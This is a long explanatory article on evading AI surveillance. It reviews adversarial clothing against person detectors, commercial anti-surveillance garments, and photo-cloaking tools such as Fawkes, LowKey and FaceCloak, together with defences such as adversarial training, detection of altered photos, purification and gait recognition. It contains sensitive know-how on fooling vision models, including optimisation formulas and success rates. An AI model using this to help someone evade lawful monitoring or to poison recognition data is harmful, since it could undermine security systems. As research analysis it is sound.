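Patterns that cover a whole garment draw people's attention. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on a battery. Several of the researchers work at China's Academy of Military Science, which helped fund the project. The work was published in 2026 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

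The shirt has four layers. The outermost is a dye that turns from black to transparent at about 30 °C. The next three are the printed adversarial pattern, silicone heating pads about a millimetre thick, and fabric that insulates the skin. When the pads warm up, the pattern starts to show after 30 seconds and appears fully within 50.

The pads' heat also interferes with thermal cameras, which record warmth instead of visible light. A program first adjusts the outline of the pads until their warm shapes hide people from a detector that works on infrared images. It then keeps that outline and chooses the colours inside it to hide people from a detector that works on ordinary video.

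In digital tests with ordinary photographs, the pattern hid 54.4% of people from YOLOv3, 49.9% from YOLOv5, 46.8% from Faster R-CNN and 38.4% from DETR, a transformer-based detector. Thys's patch, which had been very effective against YOLOv2, hid between 25% and 35% of people from the same four detectors. The results on one set of infrared images were much better, from 80.2% to 88.6%.

The researchers then made shirts from the ten patterns that performed best in digital tests and filmed people wearing them in a room, a lift, a shopping mall and a street. They report a success rate above 80% across these settings, at distances of up to 30 metres and angles within 35 degrees.

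That figure deserves some caution because the physical rate here is well above every digital result for ordinary video, whereas Xu's shirt did 17 percentage points worse against YOLOv2 on real cloth than in simulation. Choosing the ten best patterns explains part of the difference, and the wearers may have faced the camera more squarely than people in the photographs did. The paper mainly illustrates the physical tests with selected frames, so it is hard to judge how well the patterns would work on an ordinary walk past a camera.

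Hot weather could also make the pattern appear by itself, because the dye changes colour between 28 and 32 °C. The pattern then stays visible until the cloth cools a few degrees below the temperature at which it appeared. The makers could raise the switching temperature by using a different solvent in the dye.

| Design | Detectors attacked (year released) | Result with real materials | Are the detectors current? |
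|---|---|---|---|
| Thys's held-up patch | YOLOv2 (2016) | Filmed, no rate given | No |
| Xu's T-shirt | YOLOv2; Faster R-CNN (2015) | Missed in 57% and 47% of frames | No, though Faster R-CNN remains a common test model |
| Li's full garment | FastRCNN (2015); YOLOv8 (2023) | 85% with free movement | YOLOv8 is still in use, but newer versions exist |
| Long's heated shirt | YOLOv3 (2018); YOLOv5 (2020); Faster R-CNN; DETR (2020) | Above 80% | YOLOv5 is still in use; newer transformers have overtaken DETR |

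### Transformers and defences

Every detector in the table except DETR is a convolutional network, while many newer detectors are transformers. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) tested recent attacks on a wide range of detectors and found that they transferred very poorly to transformers such as DINO, a successor to DETR. These attacks changed the image file and involved no printed patches, so they are only indirect evidence about clothes. Long's digital results are consistent with this finding, since DETR was the hardest of the four detectors to evade.

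Transformers are also vulnerable, however. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes an attack that interferes directly with attention, the mechanism that links distant parts of the image, instead of lowering the detector's final scores. Detection collapsed, and a pattern computed on DETR also worked on DINO, and vice versa. This attack was again digital, but it suggests that a designer could make clothes that fool transformers by computing the pattern on one of them. A garment designed for an old version of YOLO probably won't work on transformers.

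Operators can also respond with adversarial training, in which developers add to the training set correctly labelled pictures that were altered to fool the detector, so that the detector learns to find people despite the pattern. Winter and colleagues got the most robust detectors by training on a mix of strong attacks with different aims, such as shifting the box and changing the label, rather than on any single attack.

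Another defence is to detect the patch itself. A second model can examine small areas of the picture separately, so that a patch in one area can't affect its results for the others. If it finds signs of a person where the main detector reports nobody, the system raises an alarm. *DetectorGuard* (2021) offers a defence with a mathematical guarantee against patches that hide objects, provided the patch is confined to one part of the image. A print that covers the whole body may fall outside such a guarantee, but it also gives the operator a very distinctive texture to search for.

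### What the shops sell

The best-known brand is Cap_able, an Italian company that sells brightly coloured knitwear. Its founder, Rachele Didero, began developing the idea in 2019 while studying in New York, according to the Mozilla Foundation. Dezeen's *Cap_able blocks facial recognition software with knitted clothing* repeats the company's claim that the clothes protect the wearer's facial identity without covering the face. The evidence is that YOLO either misses the wearers or labels them as animals.

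Cap_able's tests on YOLO don't show that its clothes defeat face recognition. The usual version of YOLO sorts objects into 80 classes, which include person and giraffe but not face, and it does not identify individuals. If it labels a woman in a Cap_able sweater as a giraffe, a face recognition system can still compare her face with a watchlist. In The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe*, Didero says the clothes have a success rate of about 60% against YOLO. The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology* adds that the company designed the clothes on YOLOv7 and cannot test them on private systems such as Clearview AI's.

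Adversarial Apparel's *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts* goes further, advertising patterns that "disrupt facial recognition, body mapping, and AI object detection". These are three different tasks, and the shirts leave the face bare. *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026) describes European designers who combine prints with infrared lights and signal-blocking accessories. A signal-blocking pouch can stop a phone from revealing its location but has no effect on a camera. The British brand Vollebak has shown a prototype jacket with graphene patches that change how warm it looks to a thermal camera, but they wouldn't hide the wearer from ordinary video.

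In one of the few independent tests, a Mozilla Foundation reviewer walked past an Imou home security camera in ordinary clothes and then in each product. The camera sent no alert for any of the AntiAI Clothing garments or the four Yelo Pomelo products. The review lists Cap_able among the brands tested but gives no separate result for it. The same garments failed against a program that estimates body pose from the position of the limbs.

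This is reasonable evidence that cheap patterned clothing can defeat a consumer camera's person alert, at least at the distance and in the lighting tested. It is weak evidence about anything else, because the reviewer tried only one camera and doesn't report how often each garment worked or whether a loose plain garment would have done the same. The products ranged from an $8 mask to a $770 item from Cap_able, and a higher price didn't reliably mean a better product.

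In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) worries that such clothing is "mostly security theater", since nobody has tested it seriously and a software update could defeat even a garment that had passed. This seems right for the claims about face recognition. It is too sweeping for person detectors, because several of the academic designs worked against them on real cloth, though shops don't sell those designs.

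### Bill Swearingen's noRecognition

The most ambitious commercial project is noRecognition, by the American security researcher Bill Swearingen. He presented it in August 2026 at the Black Hat and Def Con security conferences in Las Vegas. *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, a Shared Security Podcast interview about the Black Hat talk, covers, among other topics, why person detection and face recognition are different problems.

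Swearingen's software generates a pattern, tests it on a set of models, adjusts it and tries again. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports 31.7 million digital tests. Swearingen says he has beaten every model he tested, one at a time, but is still looking for one pattern that works on many models at once, which is what a passer-by would need.

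hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026) describes the research in more detail. The set contains five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition models. One of the person detectors, a version of YOLOv5, comes from the firmware of a surveillance camera already in use. That makes it more relevant than most laboratory targets, and it also shows that cameras can go on running a detector from 2020 long after better ones have appeared. In simulation, clothing that covered the body fully went undetected by this model in 148 of 240 tests, or 61.7%, and by the ordinary YOLOv5 in 90%.

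The project also corrects for an error that can inflate results of this kind. A large garment hides the outline of the body whatever its pattern, so Swearingen compares each design with a plain black garment of the same size:

$$\text{effect of the pattern}=T-B$$

The pattern's effect is the share of tests in which the patterned garment hides the wearer, minus the share for a black one. If a patterned poncho hides someone in 65% of tests and a black poncho does so in 10%, the pattern accounts for 55 percentage points. The Mozilla review had no such comparison. hamradio.my doesn't give the black garment's result for the 61.7% figure, so it is unclear how much of that figure is due to the pattern. None of the five person-detection models is a transformer.

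These results came from simulation, and Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) reported in June that testing printed fabric on physical cameras was still a goal. In the first public test, in August, Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose devices read number plates for many American police forces. According to Bitdefender, a security company, the camera recorded the car but its software logged nothing. The wheels, which the pattern did not cover, had been a problem.

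This shows that a pattern can work on a real commercial camera. But a car is large and keeps its shape, which removes the problem that Xu and Li worked hardest to solve. The project also ran the test itself, together with the car channel Donut Media. And the camera still records, as TechSpot notes, so anyone who watches the video can see a brightly patterned Yaris.

People have funded patterned clothing without waiting for tests on fabric. Swearingen asked for $5,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and by the end of August the campaign had raised more than $130,000. It closed on 5 September, according to *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026). The range includes a T-shirt, a sweatshirt and a fabric tube for the neck, made in runs of 50, and each garment has a pattern generated for one buyer. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies can't use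 them to train their systems.

Giving each garment its own pattern makes adversarial training harder, because developers can't predict the next pattern from one they have seen. But if a camera does detect the wearer, tracking software can follow the unique print from one street to the next. Police already search Flock footage by descriptions of people's clothes, as Schneier (2026) notes in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*. The neck tube is the only item that could affect face recognition directly, because the wearer can pull it up over the nose. It would then work at least partly as an ordinary face covering.

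### False faces and false number plates

A few designers have tried the opposite approach, giving the software too much to find. Adam Harvey, who made CV Dazzle, followed it with HyperFace, a textile covered in abstract shapes that a face detector mistakes for faces. He designed it to fool the same older detector, Viola-Jones, so newer software may not detect the shapes as faces.

Even if a facial recognition system detects the false faces printed on a shirt, the wearer's own face remains in the picture. The system computes an embedding for each face and compares it with the watchlist. A false face that matches nothing on the watchlist doesn't stop the system from checking the real one. False faces can help only if the system keeps a limited number of faces from each frame and drops the real one. A shirt printed with photographs of actual people could also bring the police to the wearer if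 one of the photographs is a good likeness of someone on the watchlist.

Kate Rose's label, Adversarial Fashion, applies the idea to number plate readers. Its clothes carry images of number plates, some of which spell out words from the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US constitution that restricts searches. A plate reader that films the wearer may record these plates as if they belonged to passing vehicles. Rose told Digital Trends that she is not an expert and taught herself how such systems work.

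Wearing a shirt printed with false license plates is a small-scale form of data poisoning, and it doesn't protect the wearer. If a license plate reader logs 20,000 vehicles a day and fifty people in these shirts add four false plates each, the log grows by 1%, but a search for any real plate, including the wearer's, still returns every true record. The operator can also remove most of the false records by discarding plates that aren't attached to a vehicle. If an invented plate matches a real one, the false record makes a stranger's car appear to have been somewhere it never went.

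## Altering photos before posting them

People who alter their photos before posting them are trying to make a company's record of their face inaccurate, whereas shirts printed with false number plates add junk to a database but leave the wearer's own record intact. If a woman slightly changes her pictures, Clearview AI, PimEyes and other companies that copy photos from the web may store an embedding that doesn't match her face. She then wouldn't need to change her appearance when she walks past a camera.

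Early tools for altering photos worked almost perfectly in tests, even against commercial facial recognition services. But people can't change a company's copy of a photo they have posted, and the company may later switch to software that the alteration doesn't fool. A single unaltered photo of someone, posted by anyone, may also be enough to identify them. Altering photos therefore makes most sense for people who have almost no unaltered photos online and need protection only for a while.

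### Poisoning a model and cloaking a stored photo

A company could use the photos it has collected to train a model with a separate category for each person. Altered photos would then act as data poisoning. The model would learn the wrong features for a person's name and later misidentify that person in unaltered photos.

Most large systems instead compare embeddings from a model that has already been trained and is not trained further on the woman's photos. The alteration therefore has to move the stored embedding so far that a search with an unaltered photo of her doesn't find it.

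Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, set out to poison models of the trained kind. Their free program first picks a stranger whose embeddings are very unlike the user's. For each of her photos *x* it then looks for a small change δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x\oplus\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta|<\rho$$

Here Φ is a recognition model, *x*<sub>T</sub> is a photo of the stranger and *x* ⊕ δ is the altered photo. The program makes the features that Φ computes from the altered photo as close as possible to the stranger's, while keeping the visible change below a limit ρ. A classifier trained on such photos links her name to features close to the stranger's. When a camera later supplies an unaltered picture of her, her features don't exactly match those linked to any name, so the classifier returns the name linked to the nearest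 features, which is usually someone else's.

Shan and colleagues prevented at least 95% of correct identifications in most of their laboratory tests of Fawkes. They also uploaded 50 altered photos of one team member to services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++, then searched with 32 unaltered photos of the same person. The ordinary version of Fawkes prevented identification in 100% of searches at Microsoft, 34% at Amazon and none at Face++. A stronger version, computed on a model hardened against small changes, prevented it in every search at all three.

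Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, objected that the best systems compare embeddings and don't train on each individual. They aimed at the stored embedding directly. Apart from a scaling factor for each model, their program solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\|f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(x'))\|^2+\|f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(G(x')))\|^2\Big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')$$

The altered photo is *x′*, and *A* finds, aligns and crops the face as a real system would. The first squared distance measures how far the alteration has moved the embedding. The second measures this after a slight blur *G*, so that the alteration can't depend on fine speckle that a filter would remove. The program averages both distances over *n* = 4 models so that the alteration is more likely to work on other models. LPIPS estimates how different the two photos look to a person, and α sets how much that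 difference counts.

Cherepanova and colleagues tested both programs by altering every stored photo of 100 celebrities, then searching for the celebrities with unaltered photos. The Amazon gallery also held a million photos of other people. The table shows how often each service found the right person.

| Stored photos | Amazon, top result | Amazon, top 50 results | Microsoft, top result |
|---|---|---|---|
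| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Altered with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Altered with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The Fawkes results are far worse than the 100% that Shan and colleagues reported. Their 100% came from a single person's face, and they acknowledged that they had not designed Fawkes for services that compare similarity, as Amazon's does. The top-50 column matters most for police searches that return a list, and Fawkes made almost no difference in that column.

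### One alteration against every later model

LowKey's success against Amazon was a result for one month in the life of Amazon's software. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that such results can't last, because the two sides don't move at the same time. The user alters her photo once and posts it. The company copies it and can then choose its model, next week or in ten years, knowing what tools people have used. In symbols, the photo *x′* is safe from a search with a clean picture *q* at time *t* only if

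$$\max_{f\in F_t}\big[\cos\big(f(x'),f(q)\big)-\tau_f\big]<0$$

where *F*<sub>t</sub> is the set of all models the company could use by then and τ<sub>f</sub> is the threshold for model *f*. The set only grows, so the maximum can rise but never fall. The company needs one model that works, while the alteration has to defeat them all.

Attackers and defenders can usually respond to each other's latest move, but a better photo-altering tool can't protect photos that people have already posted. A facial recognition company can ignore the newly altered photos and keep using the old ones, since a model can recognise a 30-year-old from pictures taken at 20.

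Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the argument on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, they used the tool's strongest setting to alter all of one celebrity's photos in the gallery, then had the system search for that person using unaltered photos. They repeated this with 20 different people and averaged the error rates.

They began with a company that does nothing but wait for better models:

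| Tool | Models it defeated | Models that resisted it |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | WebFace, the model used to compute the changes | All the others |
| Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | Older models, including Celeb1M (100% errors) | MagFace, adapted CLIP |
| LowKey (January 2021) | All the conventional face models, including MagFace | Adapted CLIP |

CLIP is a general model from OpenAI that links pictures with text. After some extra training on faces, its error rate was about 8% on clean photos and only 16% in searches for LowKey users.

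These results are weaker evidence about waiting than they seem, because MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0 and OpenAI released CLIP in the same month as LowKey. A company wouldn't have had to wait for the basic technology. The results mainly show that the tools transferred badly to models of a different kind, which is a separate problem for the user.

A separate experiment with pictures of objects gives better evidence of how well alterations work against newer models. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered pictures to fool four models from 2015 or earlier, then tested them on later ones. A model from December 2015 labelled only 8% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 76% of clean ones. A transformer from October 2020 labelled 57% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 83% of clean ones. The gap between clean and altered pictures was therefore 68 percentage points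 for the 2015 model and 26 for the 2020 one.

### Training on altered photos and detecting them

A company that doesn't want to wait can use the tools itself, because Fawkes and LowKey are made for ordinary people and anyone can run them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran clean photos of 265 celebrities through the tools and trained the WebFace model to recognise each person in both the clean and altered versions. They then tested it on people whose photos it had not seen in training.

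Before this training, the model failed in 55% to 77% of searches for people who had altered their photos, compared with 8% for everyone else. Afterwards, it failed no more often for them than for the average person. *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary on the work in ICLR Blogposts, puts the error rate after training at 5% to 8%. Training a model to handle photos that are already stored is much easier than making it resist every possible attack, because the alterations in those photos can't adapt to the new model.

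The company can also preserve its accuracy on unaltered photos by running its best model first and using the hardened one only when the best match has a low score. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues set the score threshold so that fewer than 2% of unaltered photos went through both models, and the combined system was at least as accurate on those photos as MagFace alone.

Altered photos were just as easy to detect. The researchers trained a small image classifier on clean and altered photos of 25 people and tested it on photos of 20 others. With both tools at full strength, it detected 99.8% of the altered photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered. Using a gentler setting in Fawkes barely helped avoid detection. A detector trained only on Fawkes also recognised LowKey's changes, with 99.4% accuracy, but one trained on LowKey detected only 44% of the photos altered with Fawkes.

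A company that detects the alterations can discard those photos and search for unaltered ones of the same person. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that the police might take an interest in people because they altered their photos. That seems unlikely for most users.

One possible defence is to add a secret random element to each user's alterations, so that training a model on one person's altered photos doesn't help it recognise another's. Neither tool had this when Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested them, and the researchers regarded its design as an open problem. Such a defence would not stop a company that waits for better facial recognition models.

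### Short-term protection and careless operators

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that no poisoning strategy can protect users' privacy. The timing argument supports this conclusion for people who want their photos to stay unrecognisable for as long as their faces stay much the same, but some people want less protection than that.

If the police keep their video of a demonstration, they can search it next year with a new model, so a protester who wants to avoid being named needs protection that lasts as long as the recording. Brief protection is enough only against live recognition, or against someone who won't keep the pictures. Even brief protection fails if the company already uses a model that resists the protester's tool. Fawkes 0.3 failed against several models that were years old when it appeared.

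Altering photos is more useful against a careless operator, such as a stalker who copies a few thousand profile pictures and searches them with an old free model. LowKey defeated every conventional face model in the tests. But even the untrained WebFace model found between a quarter and a half of the people who had altered all their photos.

Careless operators also upgrade their models sometimes, which can unintentionally undo the protection. Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so a company that changes its model has to compute new embeddings for all its stored photos, including the altered ones. If the company had a 30% chance each year of adopting a model that recognised the woman, she would have a 70% chance of still being protected after one year, but only 17% after five.

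ICLR Blogposts considers a temporary technical fix worthwhile because legislation moves slowly. That is reasonable for people who would have posted their photos anyway, since an altered photo is rarely easier to match than an unaltered one, but it is bad advice for anyone who would otherwise have posted nothing. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry most about this second group, because trusting the tool leads them to post photos that make them easier to find.

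### Photos that nobody altered

A search compares the new picture *q* with every stored photo *g*<sub>i</sub> of a person, and the best match counts:

$$s(q)=\max_i\ \cos\big(f(q),f(g_i)\big)$$

In the simplified example used earlier, the camera's picture of the woman had the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the threshold was 0.60. If she has altered all forty of her stored photos so that their embeddings are (0, 0.6, 0.8), they each score 0.48 and she avoids a match. If a colleague then posts one unaltered photo of her from an office party, with the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), it scores 0.96 and the system matches her despite the altered photos.

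Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found much the same in practice. One unaltered photo greatly reduced the protection from the tools they tested. Shan and colleagues had earlier found a similar weakness in Fawkes when it was used against systems that train on each person's photos. Once more than 15% of a user's photos were unaltered, Fawkes protected the user in fewer than 39% of searches.

Shan and colleagues proposed a decoy account as a remedy. The user posts pictures of another face, real or generated, altered so that their embeddings resemble those of her unaltered photos. A classifier then links the same features to two names and often returns the wrong one. With a decoy, Fawkes still protected the user in over 87% of searches as long as fewer than 31% of her photos were unaltered. A decoy probably helps much less against a system that lists the closest matches, because the unaltered photo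 would still appear alongside it.

Switching to a better tool doesn't fix old photos either. The Celeb1M model failed in every search when all of a person's photos had been altered with Fawkes 1.0, but it made errors in only 6% of searches when half had been altered with version 0.3 instead.

Most adults already have unaltered photos online. A company could restrict its gallery to pictures posted before the summer of 2020, when Fawkes appeared. A user can remove tags, ask friends to take pictures down, and in some places have the company delete her record. She can't alter a passport or custody photo, so none of the photo-altering tools affects a police search of official pictures.

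### Personalised masks and digital makeup

Newer tools are designed to alter photos with less computation and less visible changes. Fawkes and LowKey compute a new change for every picture, which takes time and a good graphics processor. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) describes FaceCloak, which computes one pattern per person and adds it to any photo of that person.

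FaceCloak starts from one photo. A generator produces eight artificial pictures *S*<sub>i</sub> of the same person in different poses, expressions and lighting, and the program looks for the pattern δ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\|\phi(S_i+\delta)-\phi(G^-)\|-\|\phi(S_i+\delta)-\phi(G^+)\|\Big)$$

where φ computes the embedding, *G*<sup>−</sup> is the least similar face in a collection of photos and *G*<sup>+</sup> the most similar. The pattern thus pushes her embedding towards the former and away from the latter. It may change most pixels by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and by up to 32 around the eyes, nose and mouth and in finely textured areas, where people notice it less.

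In a gallery with 10,000 pictures of strangers, 85% to 88% of the altered photos failed to bring up their owner as the top match, averaged over six models. For 79% to 83%, the owner was not among the top five matches either. Earlier methods of the same kind, which need many photos of each user, did somewhat worse.

Yahn and colleagues used the altered photo as the search picture and compared it with a gallery of unaltered photos. This resembles a situation in which a stranger copies the woman's profile picture and uses it to look for more pictures of her. The test is less informative about what happens when someone searches for a camera picture among altered photos. They tested blur, compression and changes in brightness, but did not test a commercial service or software designed to remove the pattern.

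Other tools try to make the change look natural. AMT-GAN (2022) and DiffAM (2024) add makeup such as lipstick and eye shadow to the photo. DiffAM draws it with a diffusion model, the technology behind most image generators. A filter that removes noise is likely to leave it alone. But *Machine Pareidolia* (2026) points out that the makeup looks unnatural on men and on people with darker skin, and its method changes the facial expression instead. Many people would presumably object to that as well, since they post photos to show how they looked.

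### Why published success rates were too high

Many of these methods have reported protection rates above 90% on models that their developers did not use to compute the changes. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined the tests behind thirteen of these methods' figures and found that they skipped a step every real system performs.

Most of the tests shrank the whole photo to the size the model accepts, instead of aligning and cropping the face first. When a photo 256 pixels wide shrinks to 112, each new pixel is as wide as about 2.3 old ones. In a typical aligned crop, the face region is about 199 pixels wide, so each new pixel is only as wide as 1.8 old ones. A faint pattern tuned to one pixel grid can largely cancel out on another. With MI-FGSM, a standard method, shifting the grid by half a pixel of the shrunken photo cut protection on one model by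 55 percentage points.

Parlayıcı and colleagues measured the same altered files both ways. They counted a photo as protected if its similarity to the unaltered original fell below the threshold at which 1% of strangers would match. The table also shows the results when they computed the changes for an aligned crop from the start.

| Method | Older models: whole photo | Older models: aligned face | Newer models: whole photo | Newer models: aligned face |
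|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.8% | 24.4% | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| MI-FGSM, computed for aligned faces | 68.2% | 74.6% | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| The team's own earlier method | 92.9% | 86.0% | 75.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, computed for aligned faces | 95.9% | 98.2% | 93.0% | 83.9% |

On newer models, the standard method offered almost no protection once the system aligned the face. Including alignment in the method's formula restored much of the lost protection. LowKey had already done this in 2021, which may be one reason it did so well against Amazon's face recognition. Later developers dropped the step, and none of those whose tests Parlayıcı and colleagues could check had restored it.

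Parlayıcı and colleagues also found that ten of the thirteen methods relied on the same four match thresholds, which researchers had copied from one another since 2021. On whole photos, these thresholds let 2.3% to 5.4% of strangers match instead of the intended 1%. The error inflates success rates in tests where the altered photo has to pass as a particular other person. When the team ran the published software, correcting the threshold cut the success rate from 30.2% to 14.1% for AMT-GAN and from 31.6% to 14.7% for DiffAM. The DiffAM paper had reported about 76%, and the team could not fully explain the difference. These low figures don't show how well digital makeup would protect someone who only wants to avoid recognition, because she doesn't need to pass as anyone in particular.

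Tests on commercial services confirmed the main finding. The usual whole-photo test predicted that the MI-FGSM method would protect 72.0% of photos from Face++, while the test with aligned faces predicted 13.0%. The method actually protected 13.1%. On Amazon's service, whole-photo tests predicted protection rates of 100% and 72% for two sets of altered photos, but the actual rates were 18% and 8%. Computing the changes for aligned faces raised protection on Face++ by 27 and 43 percentage points for the two methods in the table.

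A woman choosing a tool today therefore has reason to discount any success rate that comes from whole photos. Even the corrected methods may stop working, because they defeat the models of 2026 and a company can keep the photo and run newer models on it. None of these studies tested the methods against Clearview AI or PimEyes, whose galleries are the main reason to alter photos.

### Removing the changes from a photo

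Instead of changing its recognition model, a company can try to clean the photo. Purification with a diffusion model does this in two stages. The program first adds random noise ε to the altered photo *x′*:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x'+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number ᾱ<sub>t</sub> falls from 1 towards 0 as *t* increases, so a larger *t* means more noise. Enough noise hides the faint pattern but leaves the face visible. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step and, because it was trained on ordinary pictures, produces an ordinary-looking face without the pattern. Too much noise would also erase the person's features, so the operator has to choose an intermediate value of *t*.

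*Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) notes that this process also weakens tools that use a diffusion model to protect a photo, because the model tends to smooth away the changes it is supposed to add.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*, tried several cleaning methods on photos altered with Chameleon, a recent tool that makes a personal mask for each user. Most of the methods restored much of the similarity to the real person, and a restorer trained specifically to reverse such changes was the most effective. The team then built a tool by training two networks against each other, one to alter photos and the other to undo the changes. A secret key lets the owner recover an approximation of the original photo. Photos altered with this tool resisted the cleaning methods in the study much better than Chameleon's did,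 but a company can build a stronger restorer after the owner has posted them.

Purification, which tries to remove the protective changes from an image, doesn't always work. *AEGIS* (2025) reports that two common restoration programs failed to make any of its protected faces recognisable again. When the changes were fainter, the system recognised 15% of faces after the full purification procedure. The faces belonged to three-dimensional avatars, so the result is only indirect evidence about photographs. It suggests that more visible changes are harder to remove, so users have to weigh how good a photo looks against how well it is protected.

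Tools that protect artists' work from image generators have the same problem. Glaze alters pictures so that a generator can't easily learn the artist's style, and Nightshade alters them so that they corrupt generators trained on them. Both come from the University of Chicago, as does Fawkes. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective changes to images, classifies both as non-adaptive, meaning that their developers had not shown that the protection survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

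Researchers in Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio had by then presented such an attack. Their program LightShed (2025) learns what the added pattern looks like from pairs of clean and protected pictures, then estimates the pattern in a new picture and subtracts it. It detected Nightshade-protected pictures with 99.98% accuracy. Like Radiya-Dixit's team, the researchers needed only a copy of the public tool to make their training examples. Every picture artists had already published with the same protection was vulnerable.

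## What still identifies a person whose face is hidden

Altered photos and disguises protect only the face. Someone who crosses a city passes many cameras, and software can also recognise her by her walk, build and clothes. These cues are less reliable than a good picture of a face, but they can link recordings of the same person from different places. If one of those recordings shows her face clearly, the police can identify her in the rest.

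### Ten cameras in a row

Suppose a disguise prevents recognition 80% of the time and its wearer passes ten cameras. If the results were independent, she would have about an 11% chance (0.8<sup>10</sup>) of going unrecognized by all ten. If a disguise that beat one camera always beat the others, her chance would be 80%.

The true figure lies somewhere between, because much of what decides the result stays the same from camera to camera: the wearer's face, the disguise, the stored photo and often the software. Let *p* be the chance that a particular wearer escapes one camera. It differs between wearers, with an average of 0.8, and the chance of escaping *n* cameras is the average of *p*<sup>n</sup>:

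$$0.8^{\,n}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[p^{\,n}]\ \le\ 0.8$$

If half of wearers have a 99% chance of escaping recognition at each camera and the other half have a 61% chance, the average is still 80%. Over ten cameras, though, 90% of the first group and fewer than 1% of the second escape, or 46% overall, and a wearer doesn't know which group she is in.

Among the bare-faced white participants filmed by Petrelli and colleagues, the hardest man to identify was eight times harder than the easiest woman, and he was also among the hardest in disguise. The researchers found nothing in his behavior on camera to explain this. Examining five or ten frames per second instead of two made no significant difference. That suggests extra frames of one walk add little new information, although a majority vote is less sensitive to extra frames than a system that acts on the single best frame.

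How well a pattern works also depends on the software. In digital tests by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, the same chevron pattern cut one model's accuracy to 0.6% and another's only to 57.9%. If a police force runs one model on all its cameras, a pattern will tend to work on all of them or on none.

The range from 11% to 80% is based on every camera having the same average chance of missing the wearer. In practice, a single well-placed camera can matter more than all the others. If nine cameras high on walls each miss her 95% of the time, and one at eye level by a ticket barrier misses her 20% of the time, her chance of passing all ten unrecognised is about 13%, assuming the results are independent. Without the camera at the barrier, it would be 63%.

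One clear frame of a person's face can be enough to identify her in other recordings. She may leave home with her face bare, or pull down her scarf to drink, and an investigator who recognises her there can follow her coat through earlier and later footage. Stored footage may also become searchable by face in future. Flock, which makes number plate cameras, says it will not add face recognition, but *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data* (Kimery, 2026) describes a proposal by another company, VIDIZMO, to add it to exported Flock data. According to Bot Mutiny's *VIDIZMO Pitches Facial Recognition on Flock Camera Data* (2026), which summarises reporting by 404 Media, a salesperson told a deputy police chief in Tennessee that officers could search all their evidence "by face, vehicle, or object in seconds". Prices started at $127 per user per month. VIDIZMO's chief executive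 said the company had not yet run face recognition on Flock footage or built the export tool.

### Gait

Gait recognition needs a short video that shows most of the body, but the picture doesn't have to be sharp. The system in *DPAGait* (2026) shrinks each image of the walker to 64 by 64 pixels, which is too few for most faces to be usable.

That system first cuts out the walker's outline and draws the position and movement of the joints inside it. One network turns these pictures into a set of numbers *F*<sub>A</sub>. Another estimates the pose of a three-dimensional body and produces a second set, *F*<sub>B</sub>. The system then combines them:

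$$F=F_A+G\odot(F_B-F_A)$$

*G* holds a weight between 0 and 1 for each number. The closer the weight is to 1, the more the result relies on the pose rather than the outline. The weighting helps when a parked car hides the legs or a bag changes the outline.

When the researchers trained and tested the system on the same collection of videos, it ranked the right person first in 82% to 86% of searches. They used three collections, one of which came from 39 real surveillance cameras and contained 4,000 people. When they tested the system on a collection it had not trained on, its overall accuracy fell to between 26% and 47%. A police force that buys such a system will also be using it on videos it has not trained on, unless the force can retrain it on footage from its own cameras.

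Tests of a simpler version without the three-dimensional body show which changes in appearance matter. The system had been trained on videos from the same collection, which shows 1,050 people outdoors.

| Condition | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|
| Normal | 85.0% |
| Umbrella | 83.2% |
| Bag | 82.6% |
| Uniform | 82.4% |
| Changed clothing | 51.8% |
| Night | 36.2% |

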